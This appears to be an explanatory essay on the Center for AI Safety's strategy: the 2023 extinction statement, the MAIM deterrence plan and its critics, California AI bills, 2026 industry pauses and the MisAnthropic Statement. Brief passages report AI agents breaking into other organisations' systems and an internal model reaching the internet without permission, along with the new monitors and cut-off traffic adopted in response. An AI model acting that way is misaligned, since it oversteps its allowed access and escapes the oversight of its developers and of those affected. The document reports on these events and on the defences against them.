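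Even a low probability of extinction can justify a high ranking because so many lives are at stake. In a 2022 study, experienced forecasters with strong records put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. With 8 billion people alive, those figures imply about 30 million and 240 million expected deaths. Even the lower number is comparable to the higher estimates of how many people COVID-19 killed. The calculation depends on the probabilities, though, and no one has a record of forecasting extinctions. It also leaves out how much anyone can do about the risk, which was part of Lazar and colleagues' case for starting with harms that people can already study and control. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that extreme risks are possible but also puts present harms first, because researchers have limited resources.

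### What the signatories had agreed to

The sentence named no specific danger, remedy or responsible party. Signatories did not have to change anything, and the companies kept building larger models. The Center accepted this to get the signatures. The statement was meant to show that concern was widespread, which did not require a policy, and including policies on which the signatories disagreed would have divided them.

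But the statement's vagueness also weakened the signatures as evidence. On the day of its release, a LessWrong commenter wrote that the signatories could never deny having said that AI might cause extinction, then added that they might find ways to back out. The security expert Bruce Schneier did so within two days, writing in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as a comparison, meaning that AI deserved about as much effort as future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar." He concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

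Only one of the hundreds of signatories retracted, but the retraction shows that people could sign for quite different reasons. The Center did not ask signatories how likely they thought extinction was or what might cause it. Asking each of them for a probability would have made the list much more informative, though probably also shorter.

### The wording in later statements

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, quotes the 2023 statement as evidence of a "broad consensus" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. This is an overstatement, because the statement does not mention misalignment and at least one signatory did not believe in the extinction risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting the 2023 survey question to AI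 models, with a shortened version of the Center's four sources as the possible causes. The models' estimates are poor evidence about the risk because the models probably learned them partly from the surveys and the statement.

The method also spread to a later statement, which called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, written by someone who had been collecting names for it in private, praises the strategy behind the Center's sentence. That strategy was to revise a short text until the intended signatories no longer objected to it. Because the later statement called for an action, it gave up some of the breadth that the 2023 wording had gained. The head of Anthropic could sign the Center's 2023 sentence, but in November 2026 the Center issued a statement against Anthropic.

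In his January 2026 essay *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, Krueger (2026) strengthened his own wording from the 2023 statement, which had made extinction risk only one priority among others. He argued that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. Schneier, who signed the 2023 statement because he thought AI belonged in the same group as pandemics and nuclear weapons, could not have agreed to the new version.

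## National-security strategy: deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness

The 2023 statement on extinction proposed no remedy. In March 2025 Hendrycks proposed one to governments in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, written with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that superintelligence could upset the balance of power between states. They want governments to plan for it as they once planned for nuclear weapons.

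In the plan, deterrence is meant to stop any state from seizing dominance through AI, nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals, and competitiveness to strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces. Hendrycks and his co-authors oppose an American crash program modeled on the Manhattan Project because China would notice it and react.

### From spying to missiles

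The deterrence part is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). It rests on the claim that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons fast enough to dominate everyone else, perhaps even neutralizing their nuclear arsenals. Rivals therefore have reason to fear both that the state will succeed and that it will lose control of its system, which would endanger them too.

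Rivals also have the means to stop a bid for AI dominance, according to *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics that Hendrycks wrote with a researcher at the Center. Leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Most of the companies running these projects have lax security, and their chips come through fragile supply chains. States will therefore threaten to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance, and the threat should discourage such bids.

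The main example of a bid for AI dominance is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research without people. If automated researchers made progress ten times as fast as human ones, a rival six months behind would reach the leader's starting point only after the leader had made five years' worth of progress. A recursion would also leave people with little oversight of the systems it produced.

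The threatened responses form a ladder:

1. **Espionage.** States spy on rival projects to learn how far along they are.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Hackers or insiders quietly spoil training runs.
3. **Overt cyberattacks.** A state openly disables data centers or the systems that support them.
4. **Kinetic attacks.** Missiles or other weapons destroy data centers.
5. **Broader hostilities.** The attacks extend to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

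In the earlier example of two developers, a fine made it unprofitable to cut safety. No authority can fine a superpower, so under MAIM the rivals impose the penalty themselves. The plan uses deterrence to address an AI race between states. Deterrence also reduces the danger of rogue AI if it prevents a recursion.

To keep these threats from starting a war by mistake, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states explain the escalation ladder to one another, build data centers far from cities, and find ways to tell a dangerous project from one that serves consumers. They deny advocating strikes and say that MAIM describes the position AI powers are already in. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the version for general readers in TIME, is more belligerent. It urges the United States to make clear that a rival's destabilizing project will provoke retaliation, and to expand its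 capacity for cyberattacks.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Under MAD, each side can destroy the other even after being hit first, so neither attacks. MAIM is similar in that each side knows it is vulnerable, so neither has to trust the other's good intentions. Defenses can also be provocative under both. Cold War planners worried that a missile shield might let its owner strike without fear of retaliation, and a data center that nobody can sabotage might do the same for an owner in an AI race.

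Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, think the differences matter more. The table summarizes most of them.

| Question | Nuclear deterrence | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response? | A missile launch | No single event, since progress is gradual |
| Can a state see the danger? | Yes, in time to react | Perhaps the buildings, but not what the models can do |
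| Is it clear who attacked? | Yes | Often not |
| Would the response work? | Almost certainly | Uncertain, since developers can rebuild or move |
| Could the weapon act by itself? | No | Possibly |
| Do both sides understand the rules? | Yes | Not yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that several of these comparisons miss the point because MAIM relies on preemption, not retaliation. A state that disrupts a rival's project before it becomes dangerous does not need weapons that can survive a first strike. The rival also does not have to know who sabotaged it, since the prospect of sabotage makes a bid for AI dominance less attractive anyway. They consider American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program a closer parallel.

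The parallel with Iran is also weak because Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond, whereas the United States and China both do. Elsewhere in the reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that early attacks can warn a rival that it has crossed a line. Anonymous sabotage would do this poorly, because the rival would need to know who attacked and why.

### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

Nonproliferation addresses malicious use. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare AI with the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which governments already try to keep from terrorists. They propose three kinds of control.

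The first control covers chips. Governments would license exports of the most advanced chips and track where each one is to prevent smuggling. Chips that report their own location would help. The second covers model weights, which companies would have to guard against thieves and their own staff. The third covers hazardous uses, through safeguards that detect and refuse dangerous requests, much as gene-synthesis companies refuse orders for known pathogens. The Center's technical work, including circuit breakers and the WMDP test, contributes to this third control.

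The strongest security for model weights would undermine deterrence under MAIM, which depends on rivals being able to watch and disrupt each other's projects. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that someone who favors MAIM might advise companies against the highest level of cybersecurity. The compromise would be security that keeps out terrorists but not a superpower's intelligence service.

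The compromise may not hold, because a foreign service that can spy on a model can probably steal it. Theft might calm the rivalry, since a state that has copied its rival's model is no longer far behind. But it would also put the weights in the hands of a second state, which may guard them less carefully.

### Chips, drones and the race

To keep the United States competitive, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want it to make more advanced AI chips at home. The country depends heavily on Taiwan for these chips, and a Chinese invasion could cut off the supply. They also want the military to secure its supply of drones and to integrate AI carefully into command and control. Their other proposals include legal rules for AI agents and measures to keep politics stable as machines take over jobs.

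These proposals also address the AI race, though less obviously than deterrence does, because a country that is sure of keeping up has less reason to panic and cut corners. But a rival that sees the new chip factories and drones may speed up in response. In 2023, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside described how military adoption of AI pushes each side to hand more decisions to machines. The 2025 plan accepts much of that competition and relies on MAIM to keep it from becoming a bid for dominance.

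Organizational failure gets the least attention of the four sources of risk. Better security for model weights would prevent some accidents and leaks, but none of the three parts of the plan covers safety culture or how a company responds to warnings.

### When sabotage pays

A state has to decide whether to sabotage a rival's project without knowing for certain what the project is. In this invented example, the project is either a bid for dominance or ordinary commercial AI. The table gives the expected losses for the state making the decision.

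| | Bid for dominance | Ordinary project |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 100 | 0 |
| **Sabotage** | 60 | 30 |

Sabotage always brings a loss of 30, from the operation and the rival's reprisals. It also fails 30% of the time, which adds an expected loss of 30 if the project was a bid for dominance. If *p* is the chance that it was, the expected loss is 100*p* from waiting and 30 + 30*p* from sabotage. Sabotage is therefore better when *p* is above 3/7, or about 43%.

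Suppose one project in five is a bid for dominance and the state relies on its spies. If the spies are 80% accurate, they raise an alarm over 80% of the bids and mistakenly over 20% of ordinary projects. The next table shows what happens after an alarm.

| Spies' accuracy | Chance the alarm is right | Loss from waiting | Loss from sabotage | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 83% | 83 | 55 | Sabotage |
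| 80% | 50% | 50 | 45 | Sabotage |
| 60% | 27% | 27 | 38 | Wait |

If a state can tell with 95% accuracy whether a rival is making a bid for AI dominance, the rival has a 95% chance of being sabotaged if it makes one and a 5% chance if it holds back, so it does better to hold back. At 80% accuracy, half of all sabotaged projects are ordinary ones. At 60%, the state never sabotages anyone, so its threat doesn't deter rivals.

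Higher stakes make poor visibility more dangerous. If the state would lose 400 instead of 100 from a successful bid, sabotage is the better choice whenever *p* is above about 11%. A state with good spies still acts only after an alarm. But if its spies are only 60% accurate, there is a 14% chance of a bid even without an alarm, so the state does best to sabotage every project. The rival then expects to be attacked whether or not it makes a bid, so it has no reason to hold back.

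Successful deterrence can also undermine itself by making bids rare. If only one project in fifty were a bid, an alarm from the best spies in the table would be right 28% of the time. That would not justify sabotage at the original stakes, and a rival who knew this might make a bid.

The example considers only one side's choice, whereas *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the choices of both the United States and China. In the simplest, single-round version, both countries grow fastest if they cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and preemptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes more plausible when the model includes risks that would hurt both sides, such as misuse or misaligned AI. This gives some support to Hendrycks and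 his co-authors' emphasis on loss of control as a danger to everyone.

### Whether states could see the danger in time

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that states would struggle to judge a rival's AI progress. Chips and data centers are fairly easy to count, but progress also comes from new algorithms, which are harder to track. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with a strong model built with far less hardware than its American competitors used. A state might also misread what it does see. For example, it might assume that a rival is stockpiling chips for a secret project when they are meant for a national cloud service.

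Arnold adds that the work is spread across many laboratories, that a breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to report it, and that spying could itself cause a crisis. A spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it.

David Abecassis, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about controlling superintelligence, starts from the theory of deterrence. The essay, MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), speaks for its author and not for the institute. It gives seven conditions that a deterrent has to meet:

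1. A rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The other side can monitor the red line.
3. The other side can communicate it clearly.
4. The deterring state is able to carry out its threat.
5. It is willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival would gain.
7. The rival responds to costs and benefits.

MAIM is weakest on the first three. Automated AI research is a late place to draw a red line, because the system may become dangerous soon afterward. A developer could also approach that line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, but a state needs inspections, or something like them, to know when to carry out the threat.

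Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough for rivals to act. They also argue that red lines do not have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no one has taken down the American power grid.

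This example supports their point about vague red lines, but it counts against MAIM. If fear of a nuclear response keeps China from attacking the grid, it may also keep China from attacking American data centers. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same nuclear policy to argue that China could not credibly threaten sabotage.

### Whether sabotage would work

Michael Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller were among the first to criticize MAIM. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Mazarr, repeats their main objections. They argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could block any later attack. They also argued that each side would watch the other so anxiously that a misreading might start a war, a situation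 they called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

Abecassis doubts that anything short of war would do more than delay a project. Developers could restore a tampered model from its last good copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises on AI rivalry that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but both kept developing AI, at a slower pace. If sabotage can only delay a project, states would have to threaten wider attacks to deter anyone, and those are more likely to escalate.

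*Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly concludes that if AI projects became very hard to disrupt with cyberattacks or other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

The RAND critics also argued that MAIM gives a state little reason to stop, because it would lose its AI program whether it stopped or was attacked. This seems too strong, because a state that gave up only its bid for dominance could keep its ordinary AI industry, while strikes on its data centers might destroy both. But that advantage depends on the attacker being able to tell the bid from the ordinary industry, which again requires good visibility.

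Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without stopping a determined rival. Small attacks show that other states are serious and make the riskiest methods less attractive. A rival that fortifies its data centers has less money for research and reveals something about its intentions. They also say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. States would be tempted to attack on poor information even if nobody had proposed MAIM, so they think it should be compared with a race without agreed rules.

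That is a fair defense of talks, inspections and remote data centers, but a weaker one of leaving projects open to attack, because the RAND critics would also recommend talks.

### Putting odds on it

The debate has often confused two claims with each other, that states will behave as MAIM predicts and that they should. Delaney separates them and estimates the probability of the first in a scenario where the United States leads in AI. China would have to expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless (about 70% likely), then act forcefully enough to delay American AI by at least six months (60%), and the United States would then have to back down (60%). Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%.

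Raising each estimate by ten points would give a result of 39%, and lowering each by ten points would give 15%. The steps also affect one another, since China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to fight back. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that threats of sabotage might become the default relationship between states, but with considerable uncertainty about how likely or stable that would be.

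According to Delaney, whether MAIM would be good depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would help researchers solve alignment, and how a future shared with China would compare with one dominated by the United States. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless without a long pause could reasonably accept more risk of war than someone who expects companies to solve it on schedule. Research on verifying agreements is worthwhile in either case.

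### Resilience as the alternative

Critics at RAND have since proposed reducing the vulnerability of AI projects rather than relying on it. Under Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium," the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch China closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and disperse and fortify its AI systems so that no attack could cripple them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry and defenses against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy does not try to win the race or slow it down.

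Mazarr thinks fortifying data centers would make an attack on them less tempting, while Hendrycks and Khoja think it would alarm rivals more. They disagree largely about how quickly AI could advance. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would give one country control. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could create such a moment. If they are right, resilience would help the country attempting the recursion at least as much as its rivals.

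Leaders' beliefs about the speed of AI progress may matter as much as the actual speed. RAND research described by the newsletter Import AI found that preventive attacks are most likely if leaders expect advanced AI to bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting lead for whoever gets it first. Those expectations are close to the premises of MAIM, so persuading leaders of them could make an attack more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja expect intelligence agencies to reach the same conclusions on their own.

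*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, urges the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. But it rejects one of MAIM's premises, that the first country to build AGI would automatically dominate.

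In May 2026 the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told their officials to set up a channel for more discussions. The channel could help each side explain its red lines, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want, but Mazarr's mutual promises would also require one. The plan to set it up is therefore poor evidence that either government has adopted MAIM.

### A turn or an addition

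*Superintelligence Strategy* looks like a large change for an organization that set out to recruit machine-learning researchers. The table compares the Center's earlier and later work.

| | 2022–2023 | 2024 onward |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Trojan contests, courses, the extinction statement | Tests such as WMDP and MASK, plus a national-security strategy, policy essays and lobbying |
| Partners | Mostly academics | Academics, plus Scale AI and Eric Schmidt |
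| Known funding | FTX and Open Philanthropy | A mixture of donors, many of them unidentified |
| Main audience | Researchers and students | Researchers, officials, security analysts and the public |

The Center for AI Safety continued its technical research, and its *AI Safety Newsletter #49* presented both *Superintelligence Strategy* and the MASK test of honesty. Hendrycks was already concerned about military competition in 2023, when he told Time that it worried him more than competition between companies.

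The partners were also familiar, since Scale AI and Schmidt's philanthropy had already supported the Center's work on benchmarks. Funding does not obviously explain the change, because the known donors for 2024 include no defense agency, though that list is incomplete.

The proposed remedy changed most. In 2023 Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside hoped for treaties and perhaps a shared laboratory modeled on CERN. By 2025 Hendrycks was treating rivalry as a fact that governments had to manage with threats. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, which introduced the paper on an AI safety forum, he argued that governments see AI as a route to military dominance, and that neither voluntary pauses by companies nor attempts to keep governments out can change that. Hendrycks and Khoja still hope for eventual enforceable agreements, but they think states will accept inspections only under pressure.

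Efforts to reach officials also grew, with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund urging policymakers to carry out the strategy. The Center also pays for AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits and that published both Arnold's criticism and the reply. Over the same period, the computing cluster shrank and closed to general applicants. The Center added national security to its research program, and its field-building shifted somewhat from machine-learning laboratories toward people who work on policy.

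Hendrycks has less standing with this new audience of deterrence specialists than with machine-learning researchers, who knew him for tools they used every day. The specialists had their own theories and decades of evidence from the Cold War. Some took the idea seriously enough to write detailed rebuttals. Others dismissed it, including Lonergan (2025), who cited it in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* as an example of the hype about military AI.

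## Legislation, public pressure and the call for a pause

American tax law limits how much a charity like the Center can lobby officials to adopt a strategy. Under an optional formula, a charity that spends $10 million a year, about what the Center spent in 2024, can put at most $650,000 of that into lobbying. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is a legally separate organization of a type that has no such limit, but its donors can't deduct their gifts from their taxes.

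The Center says the Action Fund gathered more than 80 organizations in 2024 behind a letter asking Congress to fund the government's technical work on AI. The Fund also lobbied for money for the new US AI Safety Institute, which tests models before release. Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute, about as much as the Center took in that year. The White House had created the institute and also wanted it funded, so it is hard to tell how much the Fund's lobbying helped. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

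### California's SB 1047

The Action Fund's most ambitious project was SB 1047, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The Fund was one of three groups that sponsored it, which in California means helping to shape a bill and campaigning for it. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as a biological weapon or an attack on the power grid.

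OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Some argued that AI safety rules should be federal. Others worried that the bill would harm open-weight models, because a developer can't control what people do with a model after they download it. Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, and after Wiener made some of them, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he stopped short of endorsing it.

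The legislature passed the bill by a wide margin, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, even though a small specialized model might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model for something risky. He thought this approach could give the public a false sense of security.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which covers models above the same 10²⁶ threshold. Model size was therefore probably not the main factor, as the two bills differ far more in what they require of developers.

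| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes, for developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe | Yes | No |
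| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train, a first violation could have cost the developer $100 million under the vetoed SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which is similar to SB 53 but has a 72-hour deadline for reporting. Both laws keep SB 1047's public disclosure requirements but omit most of the provisions that would have forced developers to change their practices.

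### Short pauses in 2026

In 2026 the companies began slowing down on their own after their agents broke into other organizations' systems. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. According to Nolan, the signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours.

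| Announced | Company | What it stopped or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training, for two weeks |
| About September 1 | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most powerful models, after an internal model got onto the internet without permission |
| November 30 | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model, until at least January |

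The November entry and OpenAI's September delay are from *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up.

The companies used some of the time to improve their safeguards. OpenAI's new monitors alert its staff within 30 minutes of worrying behavior and stop the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters and said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. These measures address the failures in the Hugging Face case fairly directly.

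Meanwhile the leaders' language became much stronger. In September Amodei warned that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI should be allowed to surpass human intelligence and revising the limits over time.

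Amodei called his own speed limit a small first step. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research on more capable models. If the company finishes such a model every four months, the wait takes up about 12% of that time, and its researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime.

Both companies have acknowledged that they lose ground to competitors when they slow down. As in the earlier example of two developers, taking care is less of a disadvantage if everyone does it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of case-by-case decisions.

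### Hendrycks against the utilitarians

On September 9, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned because AI might cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center's newsletter, describes the surge of public attention that followed. On the same day, Hendrycks published *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay about the people who had stayed, in AI Frontiers, the magazine he edits.

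Hendrycks criticizes total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever produces the greatest sum of pleasure minus suffering, no matter whose. If AI systems can feel, and can feel more pleasure than people for the same electricity, the theory implies that they should get the resources. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have discussed a compromise in which such systems receive 99.99% of resources and humans the rest. Hendrycks acknowledges that most utilitarians at AI companies do not want humanity to die out, but he worries that they might accept a higher risk of extinction to keep open the chance of a vast, happy population of machines.

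Suppose a future with people firmly in control contains 1 unit of human wellbeing. Handing control to AI systems would create 1,000 units of machine wellbeing but carry a 20% chance of human extinction, reducing expected human wellbeing to 0.8 units. A total utilitarian would hand over control, because the expected total of 1,000.8 units is greater than 1.

Hendrycks prefers a theory he calls Eigenism, in which people weight others' wellbeing by how closely connected they are to them. If wellbeing is multiplied by this weight, and *w* is the weight on machines, handing over control looks better whenever 1,000*w* + 0.8 is greater than 1, which means whenever *w* is above 1 in 5,000. So in this example Eigenism protects humanity only if people care extremely little about the machines. With more machines, they would have to care even less.

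The evidence about who holds which views is weak. Hendrycks cites one computer scientist, Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, and about 5% because they expect it to be fitter. Hendrycks also lists friendships and marriages between Anthropic's leaders and founders of effective altruism, but these ties don't show what risks those people would take with everyone's lives.

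He calls the influence of utilitarianism a "severe insider threat" and suggests that, once AI can do most AI research, the US government could block utilitarians' influence inside the companies. A test of employees' moral philosophy would be hard to apply and could easily be abused. A rule about conduct, such as requiring several people to approve any new powers for an AI system, would guard against the same danger without the need to examine employees' beliefs.

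Members of the movement disagreed about the essay in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. The person who started the thread praised Hendrycks for being well informed. One commenter said Hendrycks had assumed that impartiality must be wrong because it leads to a conclusion he dislikes, and that slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too. Another worried that weighting people by their connection to us would excuse racism and sexism, but noted that Hendrycks denies this.

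The essay also breaks with the Center's past. The people it names include Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the Center's early funder, Open Philanthropy. The Center had recruited its 2022 summer students largely from effective altruism.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to build the technology it warns about and of using its reputation for safety to gain money and power. The Center's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), said the Center had "joined" a coalition. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #86* that the Center had led the effort, and the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to the Center. The announcement should have stated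 the Center's leading role as plainly as the newsletter did.

The signers include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, three winners of the Fields Medal and the legal scholars Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig. Leaders of PauseAI, a protest movement, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Two months earlier Hendrycks had quoted Verdon as an example of someone willing to see machines replace people. Hendrycks said the signers all recognize the danger of a company that thinks its own dominance serves the greater good.

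The Center made three specific charges, which Constantin reported:

- **Self-improvement.** Anthropic warns that AI capable of building better AI could escape human control, while presenting it to investors as a core advantage.
- **Pledges.** In February 2026 the company weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its public rules for when a model is too dangerous to develop further, by dropping its commitments to pause even if competitors do not.
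- **Lobbying.** The company worked to weaken AI safety bills.

The charge about pledges is the easiest to confirm, because Anthropic did change the policy. The signers say it did so "quietly", which is less fair, since the change made the news at the time. Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, said that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" (AI Now Institute, *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*). Unlike the Center, Khlaaf mainly objected that Anthropic had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to harm from current products.

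The lobbying charge is strengthened by a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices and that leaked in October. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). SB 53 uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk, but its definition determines what developers must plan for. The figures are a very demanding condition for blocking a model, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face would almost certainly not have met it.

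Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft, saying it translated proposals the company had made publicly for months and left out some newer ideas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company shows what it would settle for when it circulates a bill. Anthropic agreed to revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. By November 30 Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. The critics were largely right about the draft on this charge, and the company moved toward their position.

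On self-improvement, Amodei argues in his defense that the danger depends on developers' choices, and that careful ones can make it very small. Leaders of AI companies also tend to say that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their rivals. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and one of the signers, responded the day after the statement in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted under his username, So8res (2026). He was unsure whether it could be right to build such a technology on those grounds, but argued that anyone who does so has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

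Anthropic's more sympathetic critics compare it with its competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, written three weeks before the statement, credits the company with taking bold stands that did it real harm, and describes its safety culture as relatively strong but still inadequate. The signers and Anthropic's defenders could both be right, because the signers judge the company by whether it is safe, while its defenders mostly judge it by whether it is safer than OpenAI or xAI.

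The Center singled out the company its critics often consider the most careful. Holly Elmore of PauseAI, another signer, had given a reason for doing so in *Anthropic delenda est*, which argues that Anthropic does a harm the others do not, by spreading the idea that superintelligence can be built safely as long as the right people build it. The argument has some force, since a reassuring company can make the public less likely to demand rules. But punishing a company for weakening its pledges also teaches the others not to make any, a problem that a rule for every developer would avoid.

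The statement had about 430 signatures by the evening of November 19 (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*) and more than 1,000 within a week. Protesters had also put messages in front of Anthropic's headquarters, and petitioners said the share sale was not worth "risking lives of loved ones" (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*). Investors seem to have been unmoved, as Anthropic raised more than $81 billion, the most in any initial public offering, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

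### The call for an indefinite pause

On the day of the statement, Hendrycks told the New York Times' DealBook Summit that the largest AI training runs should stop indefinitely. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that the moderator introduced him as having been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier. Because of the timing, critics could not answer the statement or the call for a pause with the obvious reply that he was attacking one company while advising its competitors.

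His pause would still let developers train narrow systems, such as voice models or DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They could also keep selling access to their existing models, work on making those models more reliable and closing jailbreaks and hidden backdoors, and help repair critical infrastructure. Companies would keep their revenue, which should make the pause easier to accept.

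The exception for reliability would be the hardest to write into law. Making a model more reliable usually means training it further, and the Center's study of safetywashing found that scores on about half the safety tests it examined rise with general capability. A regulator could limit the amount of computing instead of judging what the training is for. Even then, inspectors would need a way to distinguish training a model from running one, because the same chips do both.

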